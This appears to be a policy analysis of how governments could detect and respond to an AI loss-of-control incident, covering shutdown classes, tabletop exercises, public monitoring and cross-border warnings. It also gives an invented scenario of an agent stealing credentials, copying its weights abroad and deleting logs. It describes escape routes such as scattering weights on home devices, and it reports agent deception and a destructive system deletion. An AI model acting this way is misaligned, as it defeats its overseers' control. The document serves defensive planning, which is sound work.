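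| Containment | Ordinary cyber defences may fail, especially if a model controls many resources before anyone notices | Prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a model | Strengthen protection of model weights |

Governments have since made progress on reporting, but the threshold for starting an emergency response is still missing. The laws in California and the EU determine when a developer must send a report, but not when officials must respond. Delay matters even in a smaller incident. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

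There is also no shared definition of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) lists several recent legal frameworks that deal with it, including California's SB 53 and a US Senate bill. But SB 53's definition requires a death or injury, whereas RAND's includes consequences that are only potentially catastrophic. Two governments using different definitions could agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether it is an emergency.

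### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers only the worst cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is useless if control cannot be regained, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to prevent such cases. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorisation, and power stations could have physical off switches that no hacker can bypass.

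The remaining cases are adversarial if an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental if people lose control without any system intending it. For example, many agents could compete for electricity faster than anyone can intervene.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. Engineers install these automatic cut-offs beforehand and can reset them quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse. An adversary would adapt to a fixed rule, so people should choose each step against it deliberately and keep that step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The measures come in three classes of severity:

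| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no more than one data centre disrupted | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI built to counter the first one |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown of AI systems, division of national networks, controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
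| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure | Shutdown of power and industrial production |

This scheme's weakness is that responders must judge the system's intent before choosing a column. Anthropic needed about six weeks to judge Mythos 5, and its verdict of recklessness fits neither column well. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification for later work and acknowledges that telling the two types apart in practice is an open problem. In the first hours, responders would do better to choose measures by what the system can reach and how fast it is spreading, because they can observe both.

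After stopping the system, responders have to remove the remaining threat before they restore normal service, because the system could return. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that has hidden pieces of its weights on thousands of home devices, along with a small program that reads the news and reassembles the model when governments relax their restrictions. A model scattered like this would run very slowly, but it would have learned from its first attempt.

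### Could a power shutdown be proportionate?

A class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care and supplies of food and water. Its aim, preventing AI from permanently taking power from humanity, is plainly legitimate. It is much harder to show that a shutdown is necessary and that it would do less harm than it would prevent.

Before cutting the world's power to stop an AI takeover, leaders should ask what the cut would achieve beyond the next most drastic measure. Suppose that a power cut would kill 100 million people, that a takeover would kill 8 billion, and that the cut would stop half of all takeovers. On these invented numbers, the cut saves more lives than it takes if the chance of a real takeover is above 2.5%. But if disconnecting networks would stop 45% of takeovers with far less harm, cutting the power adds only five percentage points, and the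 chance of a real takeover would have to be above 25% to justify it.

Gruetzemacher asks for "extremely high-confidence verification" before a class 2 shutdown, a stricter standard than either figure. This is reasonable because nobody has experience estimating the chance of a takeover, and an estimate of 25% could come from one misread log. But Gruetzemacher also concedes that such confidence may be impossible to reach quickly. The paper's rules also require the damage from an incident to roughly match the damage from containment before anyone orders containment. This works for accidents, but a capable adversary might do little visible damage until it was ready.

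Gruetzemacher would leave the shutdown order to the highest level of political authority but doesn't name an office. No head of government controls other countries' power grids. If nobody can reach the people in charge, operators might need instructions to shut down by default. This is the most dangerous idea in the paper, because a storm or a hostile state can also cut communications. It is also hard to reconcile with Gruetzemacher's warning that false alarms make automatic triggers generally unsuitable for class 2. Any such default should require positive evidence of an AI attack as well as silence from the authorities.

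Governments can already act quickly against a model that its developer still controls. SecurityWeek reports that in June 2026, a US government directive forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic complied but said the potential security issue did not justify the order. Because governments and developers can disagree about the evidence needed to switch off two products, they need to agree in advance on the standard for larger measures.

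It is also unclear how a shutdown would end, since nobody can prove that no hidden copy of the AI survives. Gruetzemacher accepts that some infrastructure might stay off indefinitely or need replacing. An automatic expiry date would give the AI a date to wait for, so it would be better to make leaders justify each remaining measure at regular reviews. Hospitals should get their electricity back long before data centres get their network connections back.

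Gruetzemacher's most practical proposal is to make a shutdown less deadly by preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup power. If this cut the deaths in the example from 100 million to 10 million, the break-even chance would fall from 25% to 2.5%. The supplies would be worth having even if no AI ever escapes, because they would also help in a war or a natural disaster.

### Senior officials rehearse a crisis

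*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three rehearsals with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet.

In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use, because criminals could switch models.

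The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem. They didn't know which critical systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. Proposals included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on vital systems. With no trustworthy assessment of their own, they depended on what FlowGPT's developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

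They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. They found it more useful to give specific advice to the most exposed organisations than to issue a general public warning or say nothing.

The designers built some of these problems into the scenario, including the government's stake in FlowGPT, so officials unsurprisingly ran into them. The argument about the threshold is better evidence because it matches the gap RAND had found a year earlier. The exercises concerned criminals, but officials would have to settle the same questions about a runaway model, with less time if it were spreading by itself. In the US, RAND runs exercises in which participants play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that would advise the president.

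One of the officials' ideas would cost little. A government that funds a developer or buys its models could make the money conditional on the company sharing specified information in an emergency.

### What outsiders can detect

Governments could depend less on developers if they could detect a loss of control from outside. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 traces that a runaway or misbehaving AI might leave in public or partly public sources. They prioritize three methods.

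The first method is to collect conversations that users post online, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues did. Bollinger and colleagues rate this method high on both feasibility and value. Shaffer Shane advised them on their study, but the method's record supports the rating.

The second is to look for a system that connects to unexpected servers or copies itself. Investigators can use public records of internet addresses and security certificates, but spotting copies this way is difficult without a regulator's access to private data. Watching traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models is more promising, because an agent must contact one of them for each step of its reasoning. Bollinger and colleagues call this the most reliable detection point available and say that outsiders need no privileged access to monitor it. That seems too optimistic, since by their own account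 the cloud companies are the ones that can see the traffic.

The third method compares a system's reports to its operators with its actions. An agent deserves attention if it does far more than its task requires or uses highly sophisticated techniques for a trivial purpose. Activity around the clock means little, because ordinary software also runs continuously.

The known incidents show how much outsiders would miss. In the British test, the agent's deception was visible on a public software site, but AISI's own security monitoring raised the alarm. Outsiders could hardly have found the Anthropic break-ins that even the victims had missed. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud company tried to fix a bug by deleting and rebuilding a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Customers could notice the outage, but finding its cause required the company's records.

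Bollinger and colleagues accept that monitoring public sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The best evidence is in developers' logs, and a model running entirely on a private computer leaves fewer traces elsewhere. But public monitoring can reveal a trend that companies have overlooked or give a regulator grounds to demand their records. Bollinger and colleagues want an international body with no industry funding to do this monitoring.

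### Warnings across borders

Countries have no established international channel for emergency warnings about a runaway AI. Their closest cooperation is on testing. A network of national AI safety institutes has run three joint exercises, the latest on how to test AI agents for leaks, fraud and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission. Britain and the US agreed in 2024 to share testing methods and exchange staff. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* argues that the EU has legal authority over AI but no testing body that companies and security agencies trust with sensitive models. Cooperation on testing would help officials understand a warning, but none of these arrangements requires anyone to send one.

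The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November 2026, is the most direct attempt to fill this gap. Its signatories committed to "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* They also promised a common framework for assessing AI risks, and developers promised ways to interrupt their models. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the signatories agreed only to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

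BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries that signed the declaration (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and counts ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on BetaKit's list, although Global News counts Japan as a supporter. The US, which has the most legal power over the leading American developers, has therefore made no commitment under the declaration, and neither has Britain, whose AISI gave the fastest warning of 2026.

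The French communiqué sets no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. He is right about enforcement, but even a voluntary list of duty officers and telephone numbers would help in an emergency, and the signatories could draw one up without a treaty.

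Chatham House similarly proposes that existing organisations prepare tools they can use without new negotiations. The UN's digital office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks that AI causes.

Secrecy and rivalry would still limit what governments tell each other. A full warning may reveal how a country's best model works, which networks are vulnerable or what its intelligence agencies can see. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI in September 2025. Even if the US and China each prepare carefully, they might not warn each other. Both would gain from exchanging narrow technical alerts, such as the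 addresses of infected servers, because a copy of the AI running in one country can attack the other.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government successfully used a private channel to handle the cryptographic weaknesses that the companies announced on 5 December 2026, though conditions were easier than they would be in a loss of control. The companies found the weaknesses independently, "promptly reported" them to the government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that they restricted access to the findings and withheld their testing methods and the dates of the discoveries.

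These findings concerned a dangerous ability, and no model had misbehaved, so the companies had less to lose by reporting them. Even so, both appear to be continuing their cryptography research after the National Security Agency reportedly asked them to suspend it. People everywhere use encryption, but the US government is the only government the companies say was told. Limiting disclosure is defensible while a flaw remains unrepaired, because every extra recipient could leak it. But if a model were already running on servers in Finland, the Finnish government would need to know within hours.

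### An invented case, hour by hour

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday in California, a developer's monitoring software flags a coding agent that has used a customer's stolen password to rent servers. The engineer on duty stops the agent within 20 minutes. Normal procedures are enough up to this point.

By 5 a.m., logs show that the agent copied the model's weights to 40 servers in Finland and Singapore and deleted the records of the transfer. The developer cannot switch off the copies running there. On the five-level scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, evidence of strategic concealment is a sign of level 4. Gomez and colleagues' procedure would escalate the case immediately. But no law requires a report that night, because the reporting deadlines that might apply in California and the EU are days away. This is the first gap in the formal procedures, and any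 quick warning depends on the developer's goodwill.

At 6 a.m. the developer calls both cloud companies. The Finnish company suspends the rented servers. The one in Singapore reasonably asks for a police request first, since the caller could be a criminal posing as an AI developer to shut down someone's website. The two companies have no agreed way to verify an emergency call. Meanwhile, the copies in Singapore break into other businesses' servers in both countries, and the number of affected machines doubles every three hours despite the suspensions.

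The developer reaches the US government at 8 a.m., and officials have to decide which agency should lead. CNAS (2025) warned that the US AI Action Plan left open questions about implementation and authority. By 11 a.m., 160 machines are affected and the officials are debating the agent's motive. Its task was to keep a long calculation running despite outages, so the copies might be crude backups, but they might also be an attempt to escape. The deleted records suggest escape, but the officials sensibly choose measures that would work in either case.

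At 2 p.m. the officials want to warn Finland and Singapore. The Paris Call's alert mechanism is not ready, and Finland signed the call but the US and Singapore did not, so the officials use existing contacts between national cybersecurity agencies. One US agency wants to keep the copies' method of attack secret because it relies on an unfixed software flaw. They compromise by giving the method only to the software's maker and sending the two governments the known addresses and a test that detects a running copy.

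By 8 p.m. there are 1,280 affected machines, and AISI has checked the test on an isolated copy. The test finds nearly every copy but wrongly flags one server in 1,000. A search of 2 million servers would therefore flag about 2,000 harmless ones, more than the number of real copies, so disconnecting every match automatically could cut off a hospital.

At 11 p.m. the three governments agree to freeze all flagged servers at the same moment, except those that support hospitals or emergency services, which staff will check by hand first. They reject shutting down whole data centres because the narrower measure will probably work. No single official can order the freeze. Finland and Singapore each instruct the companies on their own territory, while the US can direct only the developer. By then about 2,560 machines are affected, 16 times as many as at 11 a.m.

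The freeze stops the known copies. Staff check each server before restoring it, and the governments keep searching for 30 days in case a dormant copy starts running. No existing procedure specifies what evidence would justify ending the search. Stopping after 30 days without a match would be reasonable, but someone could still have a copy on a disconnected disk, so the governments would have to decide who keeps watching for it and for how long.
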